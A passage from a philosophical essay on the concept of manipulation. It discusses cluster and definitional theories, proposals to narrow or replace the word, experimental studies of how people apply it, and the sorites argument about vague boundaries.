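The metaphor of pressing buttons is less helpful in disputed cases. People praise a good coach for knowing which buttons to press with each player. Cohen counts coaches among those who manipulate others, but many people who would praise a coach this way would hesitate to call the coach manipulative, so for them the metaphor can't determine whether the word applies.

Cohen may also have given a definition after all. If an influence is manipulative exactly when it is apt to see it as operating a person like a machine, that seems to be a necessary and sufficient condition. He could reply that nobody can say when the metaphor is apt without going back to the cluster of features. The definition would then be correct but would not help anyone identify manipulation. Similarly, "funny" may mean "deserving amusement", but knowing that would not help us work out which jokes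 are funny.

### Perception and disagreement

Relying on perception is more troubling when people perceive different things. Suppose the sister in the example sees her brother's message as manipulative, and he sees it as telling her the truth about their mother. If perception constitutes the concept, what would make either of them mistaken is unclear. A birdwatcher who misidentifies a warbler can discover the mistake by catching and measuring the bird, but we have no independent test of whether someone has perceived manipulation correctly.

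Cohen expects people to agree about paradigm cases but not about every example in his book, and he thinks his theory explains why some disagreement is legitimate. However, Cohen (2023) warned in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that people risk arguing past each other when they don't realize they disagree about what "manipulation" means. Appealing to perception could make this worse, because two people who each report what they see may never discover that they are using different standards.

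The brother and sister can use the list of features to find out what they disagree about, even if they never agree. They could ask whether he knew how raw her grief was, which is a question of fact, and then whether using it matters more than being open about it, which is a question of how much weight each feature deserves. This works only if they are willing to discuss the features and don't treat their own perceptions as final.

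### What failed definitions can prove

The failure of existing definitions does not prove that no correct definition exists. Cohen reports that philosophers began to publish papers on the meaning of manipulation only in the 1970s, that few did so before the 2000s, and that the field is still at an early stage. Half a century of occasional attempts is a short time in which to find a definition. Some of the counterexamples, such as the beggar, are also open to dispute.

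A better argument for the cluster theory than this record is that it can explain why definitions of manipulation tend to fit many cases but fail with others. Cohen grants that the view of manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason covers a surprising range of examples. If each definition mistakes one or two features of a cluster for the whole, it should work well where those features are prominent and badly where other features matter more. A philosopher who still hopes for a definition could reply that each proposal so far has found part of the right one.

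A more serious worry is that the cluster theory might be too flexible to fail, because its defenders can always respond to an awkward case by giving some feature more weight. To avoid this, the theory has to make predictions that researchers could test and find false. It would count against the theory if people confidently called an influence manipulative when it had almost none of the features, or confidently denied that it was manipulative when it had nearly all of them. The theory should also predict that people will disagree most about influences that are high on some features and low on others.

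Noggle has written a response to Cohen's theory for their debate in the Journal of Practical Ethics, which plans to publish articles by four other philosophers on the exchange in March 2027.

### A shared reason against manipulation

If manipulative acts have no feature in common, there may be no reason that counts against all of them, and Cohen accepts this. A critic could object that mechanification provides such a reason, because on Cohen's theory we see every act of manipulation as operating a person like a machine, and that sounds like a failure to respect her. Cohen would have to reply that seeing an influence through this metaphor doesn't mean that the influencer really treats anyone as a thing. The father who challenges his daughter to dress faster than him works her like a mechanism in one sense, but he also loves her and pays close attention to what she is like.

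The lack of a shared reason may also matter less than it seems. There is probably no single reason to avoid all unhealthy food, since some of it has too much salt and some too much sugar, but telling people to avoid it is still sensible. Similarly, the sister can object that her brother used her grief, and the hotel's customers can object that it hid the other rooms. "Don't manipulate people" would then be a convenient summary of several pieces of moral advice. It would be less useful to someone deciding whether a particular message is acceptable, because they need to know which piece of advice applies.

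## Proposals to replace or narrow the word

If "don't manipulate people" is less useful than the specific pieces of advice it summarizes, we might do better to change what "manipulation" means or stop using the word. Philosophers use the term "conceptual engineering" for assessing a concept and deliberately revising or replacing it. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. They wanted to group objects in the solar system more usefully, not to correct a mistake in how people had been using the word.

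Explicit proposals to redesign or abolish the concept of manipulation are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions no non-definitionalist who wants people to give up the word. But several writers have proposed ways to narrow the word or work around it.

### Three ways to handle one dispute

One of Sunstein's examples is a city that requires utilities to supply clean energy by default. Customers who want to save money can opt out, but many will probably never get round to it. Suppose a critic calls this default manipulative and a supporter denies it.

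One option is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, the replacement of an everyday concept with a more exact one for a theoretical purpose. For example, temperature replaced "warm" in physics. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, as far as possible, simple. D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, suggests that we can think of definitions of manipulation as explications. His own definition is roughly "intentional, covertly non-cooperative influence", which makes a manipulator a kind of false friend. This definition suits his work on manipulative speech because it fits Paul Grice's theory that speakers normally expect each other to cooperate.

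By this definition, the default is not manipulative if the city announces it and explains the reason. But by the deliberation standard in Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025), even an announced default might be manipulative if it works through inertia. Carnap would ask which definition is more useful, not which is true, and the answer may differ between a theory of conversation and consumer law.

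In 2000, Sally Haslanger set out an approach that starts with what we want a concept to do, and the aim can be political. She proposed defining "woman" partly in terms of subordination because she wanted a concept that would help people fight injustice. If the critic and the supporter wanted a concept that helps stop powerful organizations profiting from their customers' inattention, they could define manipulation as requiring the influencer to gain at the target's expense. An energy company that made its most expensive tariff the default would then be manipulative, but the city probably would not be, since it wants cleaner air. If they instead wanted to keep governments answerable to citizens, who gained would matter less than whether residents could easily notice and reverse the default.

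David Chalmers proposed a test for verbal disputes in 2011. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. In an example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk. People who argue about whether he goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they describe both paths. The critic and the supporter, by contrast, may still disagree about how many customers know they could pay less, which a survey could settle, and about whether a city may rely on inertia to reduce pollution, which a survey could not settle.

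Some of the debate about nudges survives this test. Defenders often say that something has to be the default, so choosing it deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train with a rival for the same job. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle Jones to bump his rival out of the door. Both the argument and the answer make sense without the word "manipulation", because they are about whether we may deliberately use an influence that would have occurred anyway.

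Other disagreements may be only about the word. Martin Wilkinson says he would have been glad of automatic enrolment in a pension scheme, because it took him eight years to join one. He thinks that people who agree to a nudge might be manipulated, but that the nudge doesn't violate their autonomy. Someone else might say that if people agree to a nudge, it isn't manipulation. If both approve of the same pension schemes for the same reasons, they seem to disagree only about whether to call the schemes manipulative.

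### Barnhill's feature-first proposal

Anne Barnhill advises looking at the feature behind a complaint of manipulation and asking whether "influence of that sort" is a problem (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her advice resembles Chalmers's test, but she offers it for practical ethics.

We can try this on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that, as Sunstein recounts, obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users through an app with a personality quiz. A former employee said the firm wanted to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". At least three features might lead someone to call this manipulation:

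- The firm gathered data about the friends of people who used the app.
- It planned to fit its messages to each person's psychology.
- It meant to choose messages that worked on people's fears.

The first feature would be objectionable even if the firm had never sent anyone a message, so the objection to it is about privacy. The second, fitting a message to its audience, is often harmless, as when a candidate talks to farmers about farming. The third seems closest to what people mean by manipulation. Separating the features also shows that the firm could have wronged people even if its messages had hardly any effect.

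It is less clear how broadly to understand "influence of that sort". The sort includes flood warnings if it is "appeals to fear", but not if it is "appeals to fears that the sender thinks are groundless". Any description can face counterexamples, as a definition can, but a counterexample now counts only against a claim about one feature. We also need a way to decide which features are a problem. On Gibert's Reductive View, we would ask whether the feature infringes a right.

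### Sunstein's right against manipulation

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) wants a concept that legislators can use. He supports a moral right not to be manipulated but warns that a legal one could be too vague or too broad. Companies would have to guess what a vague law forbade, and a broad law might forbid innocent advertising. He would therefore start by prohibiting the worst practices, which he compares to theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

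In the Guardian article *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), Sunstein says that in the worst cases, people do not clearly understand that they are committing themselves to certain terms, and would refuse those terms if they had full knowledge. In an example from his book, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 of compulsory fees. Both conditions are met if a guest would have gone elsewhere had they known the price was $290 before tax. Sunstein would ban hidden fees in general, so a court would not have to ask what each guest would have done.

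He also proposes to forbid billing people on terms they did not actively agree to, unless they would clearly have agreed if asked. This rule doesn't mention manipulation, but it may apply to the clean energy default, which charges customers for more expensive energy they never chose. Suppose a survey found that 60% of them would have agreed. The city could claim that most customers wanted the default, but the other 40% would be paying for something they would have refused. The rule would have to specify whether the exception requires that each customer would have agreed, or only that most would have.

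An approximate definition is enough for rules like these, and Sunstein's book offers two quite different ones. He compares defining manipulation to interpretation as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it. For Dworkin, a judge interpreting earlier decisions looks for a principle that fits them reasonably well and presents them in their best light. A definition reached this way would partly describe how people use the word and partly propose how they should use it.

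In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) argues that followers of Kant and welfarists (who care about how well people's lives go) could both support a moral right not to be manipulated, though for different reasons.

In the Guardian article, Sunstein says that the right not to be manipulated is now where the right to privacy was in 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed it without being entirely clear about what it included. The comparison suggests that a right can be useful before anyone has defined it properly. But according to Sunstein, their thinking later helped produce rules on surveillance and even the right to same-sex marriage, so a right that starts out narrow may not stay narrow.

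### Dowding's conditions for persuasion

The political theorist Keith Dowding's *Power and persuasion* (2016) sets out two conditions that persuasion should meet, one about common reason and the other about the persuader's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they forbid appealing to reasons that the persuader does not accept or to emotions that he does not share. An atheist politician would break them by quoting scripture to win churchgoers' support for foreign aid, as would a minister who stirred up anger at a court ruling that did not anger him. Dowding admits that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets his conditions, but he thinks we can use them to judge how manipulative a discussion is.

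However, people can seem to break the conditions without manipulating anyone. A vegetarian waiter who recommends the steak because it is tender appeals to a reason that would never persuade him to eat it. Dowding could reply that the waiter does accept tenderness as a reason for customers who eat meat. The atheist cannot say the same about scripture if he thinks it has no authority for anyone. This reply seems good, but it shows that "accepting a reason" needs careful explanation.

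Dowding and Oprea's *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), which discusses nudges, no longer avoids a definition. It offers two necessary and sufficient conditions for distinguishing manipulative from non-manipulative influence, "Suitable Reason" and "Testimonial Honesty", and a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring the degree of manipulation. The conditions are also hard to apply to the energy default, because a default gives no reason. The test's name suggests that we imagine the influencer revealing what he is doing and ask how the target would respond. In that case, the city might do well if customers would keep the clean energy even after learning that officials were counting on their inertia. The return to a definition is not very surprising, since anyone who criticizes persuasion for falling short of an ideal will eventually have to say which shortcomings amount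 to manipulation.

### Replacing "this message manipulates"

Suppose Leo tries to cancel his gym membership and receives this email: "Your trainer Maya is heartbroken. Nine in ten members who leave us regain the weight within a year. Cancel now and you will lose your £20 rate for good." We could consider five separate claims instead of asking whether the email manipulates him.

| Claim | What it means here | Evidence needed |
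|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The email says something untrue or gives Leo a false belief | The gym's records, Maya's account, and what readers believe afterwards |
| Concealed purpose | The gym hides an aim from Leo | Internal plans, compared with what members assume |
| Exploited weakness | The email works through something that makes Leo choose badly | How different members respond with and without the relevant sentence, and what the gym knew about them |
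| Pressure | The gym makes leaving worse for Leo than it would otherwise be | The membership terms, and the reason for them |
| Harm | Leo ends up worse off | What he pays, how often he goes, and how similar members fare without the email |

Falsehood may be the easiest claim to check, but a true figure about weight could still mislead Leo. If nine in ten members who stay also regain the weight, leaving makes no difference. Whether the gym conceals its purpose depends on how we describe that purpose. Everyone knows that a gym wants to keep its members, but Leo may not know that this one sends the sentence about weight only to people who once told it they were worried about their weight.

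The claim that a message exploits a weakness is the hardest to prove. In an invented example, the gym sends some members the email with the sentence about weight and others the email without it. The sentence raises the share who stay from 10% to 30% among members who worry about their weight, but only from 10% to 12% among the rest. This would show that the sentence works mainly on people who worry, but not that their worry is a weakness. If leaving really did make people gain weight, worried members would have a good reason to pay more attention to the sentence. To support the claim, we would need evidence that they overreact, for example by staying and then never going to the gym.

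Judging whether the email puts pressure on Leo requires a baseline. If everyone who leaves loses the old rate because prices have gone up, the gym is only informing him of a cost. If the gym invented the rule to stop people leaving, it is pressuring him. Whether the email harms Leo depends on what he does next. If he stays for six months without going once, he has wasted £120, but if he starts exercising, the email may have done him good, whether or not it deceived him.

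The five claims leave some things out. The gym might never have checked its figure about weight, which happens to be true and relevant. None of the claims describes this, though Klenk treats such carelessness as central to manipulation. They also don't explain what is distasteful about using Leo's fondness for Maya to sell him a membership. The list fits Daphne's case poorly too, since she led Gabby by reasonable steps to an option that Gabby did not mind. The only claim that clearly applies to her is concealed purpose, which applies equally to someone planning a surprise party.

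We could add more claims to the list, as pluralists can add more items to a disjunctive definition. But leaving out a claim only leaves some questions unasked, which does less damage than the wrong verdicts that result from an incomplete definition. The list doesn't provide an overall verdict, so anyone who needs one has to decide how to combine the answers.

### Objections to changing the word

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method changes the subject. He thought that offering a scientific replacement to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is like offering a physiology textbook to someone who says he wishes he understood the human heart. Leo might have the same objection if he asked whether the gym had manipulated him and received answers to five other questions.

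Carnap compared everyday language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but not the best tool for each. The comparison is a good reply when we know the job, such as writing a law about hotel fees. It is less satisfying for Leo, who may just want to know whether to resent the email, although the five answers would help him decide.

D'Ambrosio would probably deny that the subject has changed. He thinks that English leaves open a "cloud" of definitions of manipulation, which agree about most ordinary cases but differ about unusual ones, such as whether anyone can manipulate unintentionally. On his view, anyone who defines the word chooses from this cloud for some purpose. His evidence is that philosophers have offered perhaps 20 definitions without converging on one, which would be odd if competent speakers all implicitly knew the right one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because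 people often follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and experts disagree about those rules too. The reply also defends only definitions that fit the ordinary cases. Sunstein offers his legal right only as an account of which forms of manipulation the law should forbid. As an account of all manipulation, it would change the subject, because it would not help the wife of the sulking husband.

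Critics may also worry that narrow terms leave out too much. A review in the Morning Star calls Sunstein's approach "extremely limited" and points to manipulation in advertising, lobbying and propaganda. Narrow terms can also miss new tactics. If the law requires a visible button for cancelling a subscription, a company can provide one and then make customers click through twelve more screens.

Keeping the broad word for complaints and using narrow terms for rules may help. If many people complain that the twelve screens are manipulative and no rule forbids them, legislators have a reason to work out what rule is missing. A court applying a general ban on manipulation would still have to decide whether it covered the twelve screens, and the company might not have known in advance that they were illegal. D'Ambrosio cites Friedrich Waismann's idea of "open texture", that unforeseen cases will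 eventually arise under even a precise definition.

Another worry is that a redefined word may keep its old moral force. In 1938 Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which give a word a new descriptive meaning but keep its emotional effect. If "manipulation" came to mean any influence that works through inertia, the clean energy default might attract some of the condemnation we feel for Iago. Sunstein's comparison with theft carries a similar risk, since it suits hidden fees much better than glossy advertisements. A replacement term can also lose the moral force of the original. A company that would object to being called manipulative may not mind hearing that its website "relies on inertia".

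Someone who redefines "manipulation" can avoid borrowing the word's usual moral force by stating the new definition openly and arguing separately that what it covers is wrong. Losing the old word may not matter much when the facts are bad enough, as when a hotel hides $90 of fees. Jongepier and Klenk mention a more relaxed approach, on which manipulation is usually bad but sometimes harmless or even good. People could then keep using the word to warn that something may be wrong without implying that it is.

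Finally, the replacement words may be as contested as "manipulation". Wood thought that we could identify exploitation without a moral verdict, but many people use "exploit" to mean taking unfair advantage. "Undue influence" means influence that goes beyond what is proper, and we wanted to know what is proper. The word "weakness" in the five claims about Leo's email has the same problem.

Even so, the replacements can narrow a disagreement. Leo and the gym might agree about the records, the rate and the money, and disagree only about whether his worry was a weakness. The next step would then be to find out whether members like him overreact. Legislators can sometimes avoid the contested words altogether. If they require hotels to include compulsory fees in the advertised price, nobody has to decide whether leaving them out was exploitative or undue.

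## Whether moral disapproval decides what people call manipulation

Psychologists can study how people use the word "manipulation." If the moralized view describes the ordinary concept, people's moral judgements should affect which influences they call manipulative.

### What each view predicts

Suppose letters in two towns truthfully tell residents that nine in ten of their neighbours have signed a petition. The first petition would keep a library open, and the second would keep out a hostel for refugees. If manipulation is wrongful influence, a reader who thinks only the second letter is wrong should call only that one manipulative. Changing who sent a letter could also change whether the reader calls it manipulative. On a descriptive view such as Rudinow's, the reader should give both letters the same label if they play on the same weakness in the same way.

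Not every moralized view predicts that a good aim will change whether people call something manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulation is only pro tanto wrong can say a good cause outweighs the wrong without removing it, so the label should still apply. Experiments that vary the aim therefore mainly test the stronger view that manipulation is influence that is wrong all things considered.

A shift would not prove even the stronger view, because people can apply a descriptive word in a biased way. Fans of two tennis players often disagree about whether a ball was out, even though "out" is a descriptive word. A reader who detests the hostel petition may also suspect that its organizers made up the figure. She would then call the letter manipulative because she thinks it is deceptive, which a descriptive view allows.

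### Knobe's side-effect studies

Joshua Knobe's work on intentional action is the usual model for experiments of this kind. In his 2003 study, people read about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. He knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", so the chairman's knowledge and indifference didn't change. In the first group, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the second group said he helped it intentionally.

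According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, Knobe concluded that the concept of intentional action is sensitive to how good or bad the foreseeable consequences are. But experimenters can also use such findings to discredit people's intuitions. The same entry describes work by Kneer and Machery on two drunk drivers, only one of whom has an accident. People judge the unlucky driver more negligent, apparently because hindsight leads them to overestimate how likely the accident was. That looks like a mistake about probability rather than a feature of the concept of negligence. We would need to know what caused a similar shift in the use of "manipulative" before we could interpret it.

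### The partisan nudge studies

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested whether people's opinion of a nudge depends on the politics of the policy used to illustrate it. In their first study, American adults read about five techniques, such as automatic enrolment and telling people what others do. The researchers randomly paired each technique with an example policy. The liberal examples were food stamps and safe-sex education, and the conservative ones were capital gains tax breaks and teaching intelligent design. Participants were then asked to set the example aside and rate the technique as a general approach to policy.

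The second study used one example, a law encouraging automatic enrolment in pensions, and varied whether the Bush or the Obama administration had enforced it. The last two studies tested officials. The table gives the researchers' model estimates, in standard deviations, of how much people at each end of the political scale favour the version that suits their side. A shift of 0.62 would move someone from the middle of a normal distribution to about the 73rd percentile.

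| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative policy goals | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 US adults | Obama or Bush administration | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior government leaders | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 US mayors | Safe-sex or intelligent design education | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The first result is the most secure. The effect among the mayors was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079). The second study's result was borderline (p = 0.05), and the p-value rose to 0.12 when the researchers included 73 people who already knew about the law. The first two studies also had control versions with no partisan example or sponsor, in which people's politics had almost no relation to their ratings.

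These studies are weaker evidence about the word "manipulative" than they first appear, because the researchers averaged participants' ratings of how manipulative each technique was with five other ratings. Those measured how far participants supported and opposed the technique, and how ethical, unethical and coercive they found it. Much of the shift could have come from these five ratings.

A bigger difficulty for the moralized view is that participants were judging the technique in general. Whether automatic enrolment is wrong in general does not depend on which example a researcher picks, so even people who use "manipulation" to mean "wrongful influence" should have given the same rating after either example. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that people answered an easier question, how they felt about the policy or its sponsor. If so, the shift in ratings was a mistake whatever "manipulative"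 means, and it is evidence about the people using the word rather than about the concept.

Surveys that don't mention a partisan policy have found much less political disagreement. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* (2025) asked 961 people of 46 nationalities to describe a time when they suspected someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing accounted for 45% of their examples and politics for only 3%. Political affiliation did not reliably predict how they rated these experiences. This is compatible with partisan bias, since people of different parties may share an idea of manipulation but apply it unevenly when they can see which side benefits.

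In another set of surveys, *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, people thinking about manipulation in general named research and therapy as its most common contexts. Most people presumably approve of therapy, so this is slight evidence against the view that people only call something manipulation if they disapprove of it. But the question was about manipulating people's behaviour without their awareness, and some respondents may have understood "manipulation" in the neutral sense scientists use.

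### Friends, acquaintances and an app

Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, asked Americans to rate how manipulative they would find an influence, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person read one story. In the voting story, either a close friend who shares your worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview you don't know sways you against re-electing the mayor, with or without giving reasons. In the eating story, an app recommended by a local health centre gets you to eat better, either by sending you reasons or by flashing subliminal pictures of healthy food. You either use the centre regularly and are confident that its mission fits your interests, or have never used it.

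The next table gives regression weights from 403 people who read the voting story and 428 who read the eating story. A more negative number means the factor lowered the rating more.

| Factor | Voting: manipulative | Voting: objectionable | Eating: manipulative | Eating: objectionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | −9.1 | −15 | −11 | −7.2 |
| Trusted source | −7.7 | −7.1 | −8.9 | −11 |

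People found the same influence less manipulative when it came from a trusted source, and the source mattered more than 80% as much as whether the influence offered reasons. Niker and colleagues ran a follow-up with 382 people to separate the effect of knowing someone from that of sharing their worldview. In ratings of manipulativeness, a shared worldview had a weight of −6.3, compared with −2.7 for familiarity. They suggest that this finding may partly explain the partisan nudge results.

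The moralized view can explain these results if we think a friend has more right to influence us than an acquaintance, but a descriptive view can explain them too. If a friend shares your values and dislikes the mayor, his opinion is some evidence that you would dislike the mayor if you knew more, even if he gives no reasons. An acquaintance's opinion is weaker evidence. Changing the source therefore changes how reasonable it is to go along with the influence, so the experiment doesn't vary approval alone. The aim stays the same, since the app promotes healthy eating in every version.

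The table also gives some evidence that "manipulative" doesn't simply mean "objectionable". In the eating story, source affected how objectionable people found the app more than reasons did, but reasons affected how manipulative they found it more than source did. The subliminal pictures apparently seemed manipulative even to some people who didn't much mind them. The voting story doesn't show the same reversal, although reasons affected objections much more than ratings of manipulativeness. Across individuals, the two ratings correlated at 0.62 and 0.55, so one accounts for only about 30% to 40% of the variation in the other. Some of the rest may be noise, but the pattern fits a concept with descriptive content better than one that only expresses disapproval.

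### When every aim is good

*An experimental investigation into whether choice architecture interventions are considered ethical* (Turetski, Rondina and colleagues, 2023) combined five kinds of intervention, such as defaults and reminders, with five purposes, including organ donation and flu vaccination. It also varied how each scenario explained the intervention. The 483 participants rated their agreement with several statements, including that the presentation "tried to manipulate me". The perceived threat to their autonomy depended on both the kind of intervention and its purpose.

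All five purposes are benign, so this is not the test we need. People could respond differently to flu vaccination and flood insurance because one decision seems more personal, even if they think neither aim is bad. Turetski and colleagues also treated the statement about manipulation as one of three measures of threat to autonomy, alongside statements about freedom of choice and having decisions made for you.

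*Who accepts nudges?* also varied both method and purpose, but measured how intrusive people found the nudges rather than how manipulative. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors, was 0.38 for the type of nudge and 0.02 for the behaviour it targeted. Method seems to matter far more than purpose when the purposes are all acceptable, but this might not hold if one of them were repugnant.

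### Manipulative, but not in a bad way

Another kind of experiment tests whether speakers can call something manipulative and then take back the criticism. Grice noticed that we can often cancel what we merely suggest. "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that I left some, but I can add, without contradicting myself, that I may have eaten them all. I would contradict myself if I called someone a widow and added that I don't mean her spouse has died. If "manipulative" only suggests a criticism, "manipulative, but I don't mean that as a criticism" should not sound contradictory.

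In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) used this test on twelve thick terms, including "manipulative". Some of the 779 people in their analysis read sentences in which a speaker applied one of these terms to a person or her behaviour and then denied saying anything negative (or positive, for words of praise). The rest read only comparison sentences, like those about the cookies or the widow. Everyone rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

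People found it nearly as contradictory to take back the criticism in "manipulative" as to take back part of a word's literal meaning. Sentences that took back the criticism had an average contradiction rating of 6.93 when "manipulative" described behaviour and 6.99 when it described character. Comparison sentences averaged 7.33 when they cancelled a logical consequence and about 3 when they cancelled a mere suggestion. Taking back the criticism was rated more contradictory for "cruel", at 8.05 for behaviour, and less contradictory for "cowardly", at 6.45.

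This is better evidence about the concept than the nudge studies provide, because it concerns what speakers commit themselves to by using the word. But negative terms as a group got higher ratings than positive ones, and "honest" scored only 5.12 for behaviour. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people may be less willing to let a speaker withdraw a criticism, because criticism damages someone's reputation. If so, the score for "manipulative" partly measures disapproval of the speaker. Willemsen and Reuter also point out that a word can convey an evaluation without asserting it, for instance by presupposing it, and that such an evaluation can still be hard to cancel.

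The test also used the adjective, and calling someone manipulative may be harsher than saying she once manipulated somebody. More importantly, the speaker denied saying anything negative, but did not deny that the behaviour was wrong overall. Someone could reject "manipulative, but I don't mean anything negative" and still accept that the FBI interrogator was right to manipulate the terrorist. The result therefore supports the view that manipulation is a thick concept, but gives no particular support to the view that it is always wrong all things considered.

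The result also doesn't show that disapproval comes first, because people may recognize manipulation and then morally disapprove of it. "Rude" is also hard to use without criticism (it scored 7.65 for behaviour), but we often call someone rude because we have noticed him interrupting, and we disapprove for that reason.

### Separating the method from the aim

None of these experiments keeps the method fixed, changes only whether people approve of its aim, and then reports separately whether they call it manipulation. This is difficult because a bad aim often changes other things, such as how much the influencer has to hide or how much the target stands to lose.

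One solution is to let approval vary with the reader's politics. Suppose a canvasser keeps reminding his neighbour that he once drove her to hospital, until she agrees to put up an election poster. She knows exactly what he wants and has no preference between the candidates. Half the readers learn that the poster is for a candidate they support, and the other half that it is for one they oppose. In other versions, the canvasser gives her good arguments instead, or lies to her about the other candidate.

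Researchers would ask readers whether he manipulated her and, separately, whether he did anything wrong. Some readers should answer the question about wrongness first, because those with no other way to object might say "manipulated" just to express disapproval. The researchers should also ask whether he deceived her, to identify readers who have imagined extra facts.

If manipulation means influence that is wrong all things considered, the label should change when, and only when, readers' verdict on the canvasser changes. On a descriptive view, bias aside, the label should depend on whether he used arguments, reminders or lies. The researchers could test whether a shift was bias by afterwards showing each reader the two posters side by side, the kind of comparison Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend for reducing partisan bias. Readers who then gave both canvassers the same label would be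 treating their earlier answer as a mistake. If they insisted that only the canvasser for the worse candidate had manipulated his neighbour, even though both had said and done the same things, there would be much better evidence for the moralized view than there is now.

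## What does and does not follow from a vague boundary

Even readers with no stake in the election might be unsure how many reminders it takes before the canvasser is manipulating his neighbour. As with nagging, no single reminder seems to turn one into the other, and a sceptic might conclude that there is no real difference between persuasion and manipulation.

### The sorites argument

Suppose a company that sells smoke alarms writes to a customer that her alarm is ten years old, that alarms of that age often fail, and that a new one costs £20. All of this is true. A second version of the message puts "often" in bold. Later versions describe smoke creeping under a bedroom door, adding a word or two at a time. Then the company starts sending the message twice a night, then three times. In the two-hundredth version, the customer gets forty messages a night about how her children could die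 in a fire. The company still hasn't told her anything false. The sceptic argues as follows:

1. Message 1 is not manipulative.
2. If any message in the series is not manipulative, the next one isn't either, because it is almost the same.
3. Therefore, message 200 is not manipulative.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for "heap", and usually credit the first one to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains is a heap.

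The argument depends on its second premise, which assumes that "manipulative" has what philosophers call tolerance, meaning that a very small change never affects whether the word applies. This is plausible for any two neighbouring messages, since a single adjective hardly seems enough to turn persuasion into manipulation. But the same assumption also supports the opposite conclusion. Message 200 is manipulative, and removing one word would not change that, so repeating this step leads to the conclusion that the plain message is manipulative too. Similar reasoning leads to the false conclusion that a hundred-year-old is a child, because nobody stops being a child overnight.

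The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes a further reason, from George Boolos, to reject premises of this kind. The second premise implies that if message 1 is innocent, so is message 200. Anyone who finds that claim absurd already has a counterexample to the premise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument also requires neighbouring items to differ only slightly, on a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Adding one more repetition to a message is a slight change, but adding the first lie may not be. If version 120 falsely stated that the manufacturer had recalled the customer's alarm, that sentence alone might make the message manipulative. The sorites therefore does not undermine a complaint that a hotel hides its compulsory fees, because the complaint does not depend on a long series of tiny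 changes.

### Three ways to block the argument

If the second premise is false, then by ordinary logic some message that is not manipulative is followed by one that is. This consequence seems awkward, and theories of vagueness deal with it in different ways.

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they are. Perhaps message 87 is the last innocent one. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, holds that speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Even someone who correctly judged message 87 innocent would not know that it was, because they would probably have said the same about message 88 and been wrong. On this theory, message 90 is either manipulative or not, and if two people disagree about it, one of them is right, though neither can find out which. The theory keeps ordinary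 logic intact, but it is hard to believe that our loose habits of speech could single out one message in two hundred.

Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. Suppose we could reasonably draw the line for "manipulative" anywhere between message 50 and message 150. Message 30 is innocent wherever we draw it, so "message 30 is not manipulative" is true. Message 90 is manipulative if we draw the line in some acceptable places and innocent if we draw it in others. Kit Fine argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a vague sentence is neither true nor false if it is true on some acceptable ways of making it precise and false on others. This would apply to "message 90 is manipulative". On this view, the second premise is false because every acceptable line falls between two neighbouring messages, even though no particular pair is where the line really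 falls.

This theory has some odd results too. The statement "message 90 either is or is not manipulative" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line, yet neither half of it is true. It is also unclear which lines are acceptable. If we can reasonably draw one at message 50, we can probably draw one at message 49 as well, and repeating this step leads to a new sorites paradox.

A third group of philosophers says that truth comes in degrees. Nicholas Smith argues that any adequate account of vagueness needs such degrees. Let 1 stand for complete truth and 0 for complete falsehood, and suppose that "message *n* is not manipulative" falls steadily from 1 at message 50 to 0 at message 150. It then has a value of 0.60 for message 90 and 0.59 for message 91. On a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, when *b* is lower than *a*, a conditional that leads from a statement of value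 *a* to one of value *b* has the value

1 − *a* + *b*.

"If message 90 is not manipulative, neither is message 91" therefore has the value 1 − 0.60 + 0.59 = 0.99. Each step is almost completely true, which explains why we accept it, but a hundred small losses add up to the difference between complete truth and complete falsehood.

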